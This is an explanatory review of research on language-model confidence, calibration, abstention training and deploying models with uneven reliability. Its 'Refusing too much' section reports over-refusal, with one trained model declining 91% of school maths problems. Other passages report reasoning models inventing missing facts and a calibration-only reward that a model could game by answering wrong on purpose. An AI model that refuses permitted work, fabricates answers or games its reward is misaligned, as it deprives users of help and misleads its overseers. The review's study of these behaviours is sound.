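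These figures come from the third version of the paper, which corrects a scoring error. The original scoring program often rejected correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences, and it missed 53% of one model's correct answers. The corrected results no longer support an earlier claim that less accurate models have more informative confidence. Cacioli reports that about 18% of the answers the new program rejects are also correct. If the program wrongly rejects scientific answers more often than others, that could account for part of the gap.

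Specialised questions made no such difference in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026). The study tested five models on increasingly specialised questions, covering general knowledge, academic subjects and medicine. In most of the methods compared, the model wrote several answers, and the researchers derived a confidence score from the probability the model gave that its chosen answer was right.

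GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 74% on general questions to 45% on medical ones. With the best method for each set, its ranking score was 0.71 on general questions, 0.62 on academic ones and 0.67 on medical ones. Ministral 3B, a far smaller model, answered about a fifth of the medical questions correctly, but its ranking score on them was 0.74, higher than GPT-4.1's.

Choosing the best of nine methods after seeing the results inflates every score, and no single method was best throughout. The scores still aren't high, since a score of 0.67 means that a wrong answer gets more confidence than a right one in about a third of comparisons. The general-knowledge questions are an odd baseline for an ordinary domain because they come from a test built around popular misconceptions, where one would expect models to be unusually sure of false answers.

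The two studies' findings can both be correct, because they measure confidence differently and a medical exam has little in common with science trivia. More importantly, a ranking score ignores the overall level of confidence. In medicine, a model could assign 95% confidence to its right answers and 90% to its wrong ones, and get a perfect ranking score while being wrong half the time. Kapikiran and colleagues therefore show that models can rank their answers by likely correctness within a difficult domain, but not that models are less confident in difficult domains than in easier ones.

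Confidence may not be the best self-rating for predicting a model's failures. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 tasks and rate each response from 1 to 10 for confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities. Effort or ability was usually the best predictor of failure. On the harder tasks, each model's best rating had a ranking score 7 to 9 points higher than confidence, on a scale of 100. Picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results guarantees some gain, but effort also improved predictions when the researchers added it to confidence in a statistical model.

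Models' ratings of effort predicted failure best on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, while their ratings of ability and confidence did better on tasks that mostly needed recall. Each extra step of reasoning gives a model another chance to go wrong, but recalling a wrong birthday takes no more steps than recalling the right one.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's internal activity that it recognizes a gap in its knowledge. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked Google's small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

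One feature was active almost only on known entities, and another almost only on unknown ones. The unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan", to the invented player Wilson Brown and to the nonexistent film *20 Angry Men*. The same two features distinguished known from unknown entities for all four kinds of entity, so the model hadn't learned a separate signal for each.

The researchers then changed the features' strength to test whether this affected the answers. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smallest Gemma 2 chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also made it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

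The autoencoder was trained on the base model, before any chat training, so the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names must arise in pretraining. Post-training apparently connects that distinction to phrases like "I don't have access to that information". The unknown-entity feature also interferes with recall directly, by weakening the parts of the network that attend to the name and retrieve facts about it.

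Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar mechanism. Features that lead it to say "I can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Michael Jordan's name suppresses the refusal, so the model correctly answers which sport he plays. The model declines to answer questions about Michael Batkin, an invented name, because no familiar name suppresses the refusal.

The flaw appears when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Karpathy's name had activated features for familiar names, which weakened the refusal, and the model then produced a plausible guess. Asked the same about a less well-known researcher, it declined to name one. When researchers weakened the features for familiar names, the model declined the Karpathy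 question as well. They needed unusually strong interventions to get such effects, so they had probably found only part of the mechanism.

Thin data coverage could therefore be most dangerous on topics closely related to well-covered ones. A model that has read thousands of pages about a footballer may be more likely to invent an answer about the footballer's tax dispute than about a stranger's. None of this amounts to a domain-by-domain profile of the model's abilities, though. Ferrando and colleagues warn that the features may be specific to recalling facts about entities, and a model that recognises names well may have no internal record of being weak at tax law.

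### Knowing a weakness and acting on it

A model with an accurate profile of its strengths and weaknesses would still have to act on it. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested this on 16 models from eight laboratories. The models first answered up to 5,000 questions in eight domains, and a domain counted as weak for a model if the model's accuracy there was below its own median. They then worked on nearly 600 tasks, each with two parts that called for different skills. On each part, a model could do the work itself, use a tool or pass the work to a person.

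The main measure is the *confident failure rate*, the share of the weak-domain parts on which the model went ahead alone and got the answer wrong. Four versions of the setup gave these averages:

| Setup | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about weak domains | 0.600 |
| Prompt includes the model's own scores | 0.605 |
| Scores and an instruction to act on them | 0.514 |
| An outside program routes the work by score | 0.143 |

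Showing models their scores made no difference. In LADDER, every model could repeat such scores accurately, so the problem was probably that nothing in the prompt connected the scores to asking for help. An explicit instruction helped somewhat, but taking the decision away from the model helped far more.

The router's result is less impressive than it looks because a failure counts only if the model went ahead alone in a weak domain, which the router exists to prevent. A program that handed off every part of every task would get a perfect score. The model would have done about 39% of the handed-off work correctly, and the rate of 0.143 doesn't measure whether the person or tool that received the work got it right. Wang found that the helper got only about half of 540 handed-off parts right, which still raised overall success from 37% to 47.5%. A helper that was right 80% of the time would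 have raised it to about 62%.

*MIRROR* has a single author, and some of its figures are inconsistent. It gives the reduction in confident failures as 76% in most places and 62% in one. The labels on a graph of the main result give the number of models as both 10 and 16, and the highest failure rate without help is 0.937 in the text but 1.000 in the results table. The paper also treats a gap between models' accuracy in two question formats as evidence of overconfidence, although neither accuracy figure measures confidence. The comparison between the four setups doesn't depend on that gap, but the comparison should be replicated, especially since only one of the 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was a leading commercial model.

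In a separate experiment, all 16 models overestimated how well they would do on tasks that combined two domains. Each put its average chance of success above 73%, but none succeeded on more than 54%. If a task needs two skills and a model has an independent 70% chance of getting each part right, it will get both right only 49% of the time. A model that knew exactly how good it was in each domain would therefore still overestimate its chances if it didn't work out how its weaknesses combine.

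*MIRROR* changed only the prompts and the surrounding software. Wang allows that training might succeed where showing a model its scores did not.

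## Training models to decline questions they would get wrong

Showing models their own weak scores did little to make them hand work over. One likely reason is that training and testing have rewarded them for answering even when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues compare a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. The student should always guess, because even a 1% chance of a point is better than none. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only a little.

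### What a wrong answer should cost

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined to answer 52%. Kalai and colleagues point out that o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors.

Penalising mistakes changes the incentive. As in the earlier scoring example, a penalty of *L* points makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *L*/(1 + *L*). To set that threshold at a chosen confidence *t*, the tester needs a penalty of

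*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. For *t* = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points.

The tester should also state the penalty in the question, because a model can't adjust to it otherwise. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four leading models with the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried a check in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers conflict. The table shows the average score per question with a one-point penalty for each mistake.

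| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model, and the check helped further. But when the prompt included no scoring rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer competing on accuracy has a reason to leave it out. The models also adjusted too little to the stated penalty. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better by declining every question. Users seldom state a penalty, which is a reason to train models to abstain without one.

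### Teaching refusals by example

R-Tuning, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, fine-tunes a model to respond "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, built a version of it to compare with their own method. They had a model answer each training question 256 times. If every answer was wrong, they replaced the reference answer with "I don't know", then fine-tuned the model on the whole set. The questions came from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG's test questions, answered without any documents to consult, in percent:

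| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 28.9 | 71.1 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 25.8 | 39.5 | 34.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, no credit for abstaining | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning led the model to answer every question, and it got most of them wrong. Many of the reference answers were facts it didn't know, and Wei and colleagues suggest that training on such answers encourages a model to go beyond its knowledge on other questions too. Similarly, according to Kalai and colleagues, a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on new information can reduce hallucination at first and increase it later. A developer who tries to fill a gap in a sparse domain by fine-tuning on a few hundred unfamiliar facts may therefore mostly teach the model to guess.

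R-Tuning brought abstention back, but compared with the untrained model, it reduced right answers by 14 points and wrong answers by only 5. Some of the loss of right answers probably comes from fine-tuning itself, since the model trained only on reference answers lost 11 points. The labels are also fixed before training starts, even though training changes what the model can recall.

### Rewarding an abstention

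TruthRL uses reinforcement learning instead, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. As before, training makes attempts more likely if they score above the average for their question. Suppose one of eight attempts is right, four are wrong and three abstain. The average reward is −3/8, so abstentions, which score 0, are above average and become more likely. If four attempts are right, one is wrong and three abstain, the average is +3/8, and abstentions become less likely. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it gets wrong more often than right. When Wei and colleagues gave abstentions the same −1 as wrong answers, the model soon stopped abstaining.

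On CRAG, TruthRL lowered Llama's share of right answers by 1.4 points and its share of wrong answers by 28 points, a far better tradeoff than R-Tuning's. With retrieved documents in the prompt, the share of right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and the share of wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%.

Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for abstaining. With a reward of *a*, answering pays only if *p* − (1 − *p*) is greater than *a*, or *p* is greater than (1 + *a*)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 therefore correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. With retrieved documents, the results in percent were:

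| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

The paper concludes that a neutral reward for declining is best, but its main score is right answers minus wrong ones, which is exactly what the neutral reward trains the model to maximize. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 reduced right answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6 points. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good, as it might in medicine.

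A developer who trains with one penalty sets one threshold for every user and domain. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) tries to avoid this by training a model to follow whatever confidence target it is given. Changing the incentive may also have less effect than the formula predicts. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), models trained with different incentives tend to have similar answer rates. The paper therefore recommends training a model only to do the task well and leaving abstention to a separate confidence estimator. It also warns that comparing methods at different answer rates can make a more cautious model seem better at judging what it knows.

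### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model that states an accurate confidence lets each user choose a threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this with a method called RLCR. The model reasons about a question, answers it, considers how the answer might be wrong, and gives a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

reward = *correct* − (*q* − *correct*)²

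where *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 30% confidence, a right answer earns 0.51 and a wrong one loses only 0.09.

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when the model's stated probability *q* equals *p*, and that maximum is *p*². The model therefore gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability.

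Without the first term, a model could get the maximum reward by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a comparison in which two models rewarded only for calibration ended up with zero accuracy, and the better calibrated one had a calibration error of just 0.005. The squared penalty also matters, because with a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer at 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero a model could get for the same deliberate error.

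Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the answer would often be uncertain. Accuracy rose from 39.7% before training to 63.0% with training for right answers alone and to 62.1% with RLCR. The calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.53 before training, 0.37 after training for right answers and 0.03 after RLCR.

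Much of the benefit came from the reward rather than the extra reasoning about uncertainty. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip that reasoning, its calibration error rose only to 0.09. Asking the other model to reason about uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Reasoning models and missing information

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning still rewards only right answers. To see how this affects abstention, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential information, such as one that gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose without stating the dog's weight. The team also made unanswerable versions of mathematics and science questions by deleting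 everything before the final question.

Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, the subjects reasoning training concentrates on. The models often mentioned the uncertainty in their reasoning, but then invented the missing information and gave a definite answer. Allowing longer reasoning raised accuracy on ordinary problems but generally made the models worse at abstaining. Tests of a model after each stage of its post-training showed that the stage with verifiable rewards reduced abstention.

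Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Scores varied widely between datasets, from nearly perfect on questions whose answers are famously unknown to nearly zero on medical questions with missing details. Another language model labeled each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time, so its mistakes can't explain differences this large.

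*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often failed to abstain from unsolvable problems, even though their internal states indicated whether a problem was solvable. Training had not connected this internal information to the models' responses.

Reasoning doesn't always make models abstain less. In the AA-Omniscience results from March 2026, GPT-5.1 abstained much more with reasoning than without it, while GLM-4.6 almost stopped abstaining with it. The models in AbstentionBench are also older, and the 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models. More fundamentally, nobody could answer most of AbstentionBench's questions, whereas a question about irrigation law may have a good answer that the model never learned. A model could learn to notice that a question leaves out a dog's weight without getting better at recognizing what it doesn't know.

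### Whether abstention carries over to new domains

A developer can train a model to abstain using trivia, where questions with known answers are plentiful, but users need abstention most in domains where such questions are scarce. Whether the training helps in those domains depends on what the model learns from it. If it learns to abstain whenever some internal signal of confidence is low, the training will help in another domain only to the extent that the signal is low there when the model is likely to be wrong. The model in the opening example was 80% confident everywhere but right only 65% of the time in a domain with little training data. Perfect training in the well-covered domain would not prevent any errors in the other one, because the model is just as confident there.

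*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Feng and colleagues as evidence that abstention taught by fine-tuning generalises poorly across domains. The RLCR experiments give more detail. Damani and colleagues ran them twice, once training on HotpotQA and once on mathematics problems, and tested each model on five or six datasets from outside its training domain. The table shows the calibration errors.

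| Training domain | Reward | Error in that domain | Average error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Untrained model | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Right answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Untrained model | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Right answers only | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Training for right answers improved calibration in the training domain, HotpotQA, but made it worse elsewhere. RLCR improved calibration in both, but its calibration error was still seven times as high outside HotpotQA as within it. Outside HotpotQA, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 21 percentage points, so a user who accepts only answers above 75% confidence can't expect three-quarters of them to be right.

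The model's ability to rank its answers carried over much better. After training on HotpotQA, the model gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one in 69% of comparisons in that domain and 68% elsewhere. After training on mathematics, the figures were 67% and 60%. Similarly, Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that a predictor trained on trivia ranked other kinds of question fairly well but gave estimates that were too high or too low overall. A model trained elsewhere may therefore be useful for deciding which answers in a new domain to check first, but its threshold for answering needs to be reset.

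TruthRL's results fit this reading. Wei and colleagues trained their models only on CRAG and tested them on three other sets of factual questions. The table shows Llama's results without documents. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of the model's answers that were right.

| Test | Right before training | Right after | Declined after | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
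| CRAG | 40.1% | 38.7% | 45.0% | 70% |
| Natural Questions | 43.9% | 43.8% | 25.3% | 59% |
| HotpotQA | 34.0% | 33.2% | 47.9% | 64% |
| MuSiQue | 10.5% | 8.2% | 75.8% | 34% |

The model declined most often on MuSiQue, the dataset whose questions it was least able to answer, so it had learned more than the surface features of CRAG questions. It declined three-quarters of the MuSiQue questions but should have declined more. Only 34% of the answers it gave were correct, and the reward makes answering better than declining only when the chance of being correct is above 50%.

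Other tests gave mixed results on how far abstention generalises. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models on questions whose answers change over time, such as who held an office in a given year, and found that abstention did not transfer easily to other kinds of questions. Reinforcement learning also made the models overconfident. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports better results from reinforcement learning on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The model declined more unanswerable questions across eight domains and better explained what was wrong with them, while its accuracy on answerable questions stayed about the same or rose slightly. The paper cites results on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, as one sign that the behaviour extends to rare topics.

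Training on facts the model has only just learned offers a cleaner test. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) ask a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, ask whether it knows the answer. The model earns one point for a right answer and one for a correct yes or no about whether it knows. To train the model, they make many copies with small random changes to the parameters, score each copy, and shift the original towards the changes that scored well. They use this method instead of ordinary reinforcement learning because the score depends on two separate conversations.

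This worked on trivia and carried over to a prompt not used in training, which allowed "I don't know". With that prompt, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model chose correctly between answering and abstaining 78% of the time, up from 60%. Park and colleagues also report improvements in languages other than English.

Park and colleagues then taught a smaller Qwen model facts about invented events before training it, on ordinary trivia, to report whether it knew an answer. Because the events were fictional, the model couldn't have learned from pretraining which of them were familiar. A measure of how well its yes-or-no responses separated known from unknown facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, where zero means no separation, and they take this as evidence that the model uses its internal state. However, the model could answer 51.1% of the questions, but only 49.0% of its responses about whether it knew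 were correct, down from 53.9%. If there was any positive separation, these two figures are possible only if the model answered yes for fewer than about 3% of the questions. It therefore answered no for almost everything, including the half it knew, and a separation score based on so few yeses is weak evidence.

Most of these tests measure transfer between well-known English benchmarks. An experiment that trained a model to abstain in one domain, then measured abstention across many others ranked by data coverage, would be much more informative, but no one seems to have published one.

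### Refusing too much

Abstention training can also make a model refuse whole kinds of question. Wei and colleagues tested their CRAG-trained Llama models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without that training, the model got 83.0% right. The model trained with R-Tuning declined 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right, while the one trained with TruthRL declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

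R-Tuning may have taught the model to decline anything unlike the questions it had learned to answer. It may also have made the model worse at answering correctly, as fine-tuning on reference answers alone did. That cut accuracy to 16.3%, probably because the training examples were short answers without any working. If R-Tuning had the same effect, the weakened model was right to decline many of the questions, but its refusals didn't help users who needed a calculation done. R-Tuning's rate of wrong answers was 6.4%, against 12.7% for TruthRL, so a developer who measured only that rate would have preferred R-Tuning here.

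Refusing by topic would be a particular problem in a sparse domain, where a model may still answer many questions correctly. If a model that is right about Lithuanian law 40% of the time declines every question on the subject, its users lose those correct answers and learn nothing about which answers to trust. Training examples can easily teach this behaviour if nearly all the questions about Lithuanian law are labelled "I don't know", because the model can then predict the label from the subject alone. A test for over-refusal therefore has to include questions from the weak domain that the model could answer before it was trained to decline.

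The size of the reward for abstaining also matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards could greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

### When there are few answers to learn from

R-Tuning, TruthRL and RLCR all need questions with reference answers to identify which of the model's attempts are wrong. For RLCR, Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions in one experiment and 15,000 in the other. Trivia and mathematics can supply that many. The domains that most need their own examples for training abstention have the fewest, and for one of them, teaching early reading in Kiswahili, specialists would have to write the questions.

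Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, try to calibrate a model without reference answers. Their method relies on Kadavath and colleagues' finding that a model is often better at judging a proposed answer than at stating its confidence while answering. The original model estimates the probability that its answer is true and compares it with the same estimate for several alternatives. If the result differs clearly from the stated confidence, a small update moves the stated confidence towards it. A program monitors how uncertain the model's output is and starts a round of 50 questions when changes in that uncertainty suggest a new subject.

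On a stream of 2,000 questions covering school mathematics, academic subjects, science and popular misconceptions, this method reduced calibration error by 56–78% in four small models. For Llama 3.2 3B, the error fell from 0.170 to 0.050. The researchers chose these models because their judgments of proposed answers were already better calibrated than their stated confidence. In a domain that is scarce in its training data, a model may be no better at recognising a right answer than at producing one, and the updates would move its confidence towards another poor estimate.

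In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and keep the model from memorising most facts in every domain. Before pretraining, a program replaces the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders such as PERSON184, using the same placeholder for a name throughout a document. The model can still learn how sentences and arguments work, but has little chance to learn facts about anyone in particular. When someone asks a question, the program replaces the names in the question and the supplied documents, then restores them in the answer.

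The team trained matched pairs of models with up to 3 billion parameters, one on the original text and one on the anonymised text, and fine-tuned both for each test. Without documents, the models trained on anonymised text performed close to chance. With passages from a Wikipedia search, one of these models, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 63.4% on trivia and abstained on 17% of the questions, while the matching model trained on the original text scored 52.8% and abstained on 10%. On another test, the first model's advantage was larger when the search had missed the relevant passage (62.7 against 54.3) than when it had found it (89.4 against 86.1).

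Such a model should rely on the documents in every domain, so it doesn't need to identify the ones where it is weak. But it also loses the common facts that ordinary models recall reliably, so it depends on the search even for those. In a domain with few documents, it would often have to decline to answer. The models were tiny by current standards and were trained on at most 20 billion tokens, so the comparison can't show how much a leading model would lose.

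## Deciding where to use a model of uneven reliability

Organisations have to decide which tasks to give a model without knowing exactly where it is weak. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. GPT-4 greatly improved the consultants' work on one set of tasks but made them less accurate on another task that seemed about as difficult.

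### Consultants with and without GPT-4

Every consultant first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting it.

About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, in 18 tasks that ranged from brainstorming to writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 was good at this kind of work. Consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. Graders gave their answers an average of 5.7 to 5.9 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for consultants without AI.

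The other half advised a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed the answer. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with both GPT-4 and the training. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, but both did clearly worse than the consultants without AI.

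Graders who didn't know the right answer nonetheless rated the recommendations written with GPT-4 as 18–25% more coherent, and the increase was similar for wrong recommendations. A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they read would have tended to prefer the less accurate group's work.

The researchers designed the brand task to be one that GPT-4 handled badly, and it was the only such task. The experiment therefore can't show how often consultants come across tasks like it. Current models are also far better than the GPT-4 of 2023. Still, the experiment shows that skilled professionals doing a familiar kind of work can fail to notice when a model's output is misleading.

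### Gaps between known answers

The economist Joshua Gans has proposed a mathematical explanation of why good average quality can hide such failures. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI system knows the right answers at points scattered along the line and estimates the others from the nearest known answer on each side. The right answer changes randomly from one point to the next, so the estimates are least reliable far from any known answer. For a task at distance *d* from one end of a gap of length *X*, the expected squared error is

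error = *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*

This is zero at both ends of the gap, highest in the middle, and *X*/6 on average.

Long gaps contain more tasks than short ones, so users encounter them more often than a simple average of the gaps would suggest. Gans compares the line to a bridge that alternates between 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the bridge's length consists of long spans. At a random point on the bridge, the average length of the span underfoot is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. In general,

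average gap a user meets = average gap × (1 + *CV*²)

where *CV* is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. For the bridge, *CV* is 3/5, which gives 5 × 1.36 = 6.8. If the known answers are scattered completely at random, *CV* is 1, and users experience twice the error that a benchmark would find if it gave every gap equal weight.

Doubling the number of known answers on the bridge would shrink the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the long spans would still make up 80% of its length. A larger model can therefore make smaller errors everywhere, while its errors in weak domains stay just as large relative to those in strong ones.

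Users who know only a model's average quality must rely on it for everything or for nothing. If they knew its likely error on each task, they could use it on tasks similar to those with known answers and avoid it elsewhere. The model would then be useful even if its average error were too high for general use.

This is a theoretical claim, and one of its assumptions is doubtful. It assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, but people often ask about popular subjects, which training data also tend to cover well. Their tasks would then fall in long gaps less often, and they might even see fewer errors than the benchmark suggests. Whether an organisation sees more errors or fewer depends on what it uses the model for.

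### When a workplace does worse than the benchmark

In a second paper, Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, finds that a system does worse in an organisation than on a benchmark if, and only if, it is weakest at the tasks that the organisation "uses most". A short derivation shows why. Suppose tasks of type *k* have an error rate of *e*ₖ and make up a share *b*ₖ of the benchmark and *w*ₖ of the organisation's work. If the error rates are the same in both places,

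loss in use − benchmark loss = Σ(*w*ₖ − *b*ₖ)*e*ₖ

Let *m*ₖ = *w*ₖ/*b*ₖ, which is above 1 for tasks that are more common at work than in the benchmark. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the average of *m*, weighted by the benchmark shares, is also 1. The difference can then be rewritten as

Σ*b*ₖ(*m*ₖ − 1)*e*ₖ = Cov(*m*, *e*)

This is the covariance between relative use and error rate, again weighted by the benchmark shares. It is positive when tasks that make up a larger share of work than of the benchmark tend to have higher error rates.

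If a system gets 2% of routine tasks and 30% of specialised tasks wrong, its error rate on a benchmark with 80% routine and 20% specialised tasks is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%. In a workplace where 30% of tasks are routine and 70% are specialised, the same system has an error rate of 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 30% = 21.6%, nearly three times as high.

"Uses most" has to mean "uses more than the benchmark does". If 60% of the work were routine, the workplace's most common tasks would be the ones the system handles best, but the system's error rate would still be 13.2%, compared with 7.6% on the benchmark.

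The mix of tasks can also change which system is better. A second system that gets 8% of routine tasks and 12% of specialised ones wrong would do worse on the benchmark, with an error rate of 8.8%. In the workplace with mostly specialised tasks, its error rate would be 10.8%, half that of the first system.

Gans recommends that providers report performance by type of task, so that organisations can apply their own weights. The weighting requires actual error rates, which the colour maps for AA-Omniscience don't provide.

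### The same legal problem in three cities

The categories also have to be narrow, because a single error rate for "law" can hide large differences. *Place Matters* (2025) tested GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on the law of Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Statutes in different places are hard to compare directly, so the researchers gave the models legal problems that can arise anywhere, asked for the law that would resolve them in each city, and checked the answers by hand. The rate of invented legal facts differed significantly between the cities.

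A firm that tested a model only on London problems would therefore have the wrong error rate for its Sydney office. The researchers considered whether places with more training data had fewer errors, using the size of the jurisdiction as a proxy for the amount of data, but three cities are too few to establish a trend. All three are also large and English-speaking, so error rates could differ much more for a place like Lithuania.

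The study measured errors in answers to constructed problems, not harm to clients. But errors that nobody catches can do serious harm. Dell'Acqua and colleagues mention lawyers in New York who submitted briefs containing six fictitious cases.

*Place Matters* also found that when several answers to the same problem were sampled, hallucinations were much rarer where more of the answers agreed. A firm could use this agreement as a confidence score even in a city for which it has no error rate, although it would need some checked answers from that city to know how much agreement is enough.

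### Restricting use and setting a threshold

The simplest policy is to use a model only for types of task on which it has done well in testing. In the example, the workplace would give the model the routine tasks, on which its error rate is 2%, and leave the other 70% of the work to people. The policy requires an error rate for each type of task, which is hard to get where few experts are available to write test questions.

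The workplace also needs a reliable way to sort incoming tasks. Suppose that 70 of every 100 tasks are specialised, and the workplace mistakes seven of those for routine ones. The model then handles 37 tasks and makes an average of 0.6 errors on the 30 routine tasks and 2.1 on the seven specialised ones. Its error rate is 7.3%, more than three times what the workplace expected.

A more flexible policy is to accept answers of any type if the model's confidence is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, a tester sorts the test answers from most to least confident, calculates the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on, and plots it against the answer rate (the share of questions answered). If confidence is informative, the error rate is low for the most confident answers and rises towards the model's overall error rate as less confident answers are included. The curve is roughly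 flat if confidence is useless.

The curve depends only on how well confidence ranks the answers, so the tester can allow for general overconfidence by choosing a higher threshold. But a curve measured on one mix of tasks may be wrong for another. Suppose that a medium threshold lets the model answer 90% of routine tasks with a 1% error rate, and 50% of specialised tasks with a 16% error rate. A high threshold lets it answer 70% of routine tasks with a 0.5% error rate, and 20% of specialised tasks with a 5% error rate. For the benchmark and workplace in the example, the results would be:

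| Threshold | Benchmark answer rate | Benchmark error rate | Workplace answer rate | Workplace error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 7.6% | 100% | 21.6% |
| Medium | 82% | 2.8% | 62% | 9.5% |
| High | 60% | 0.8% | 35% | 2.3% |

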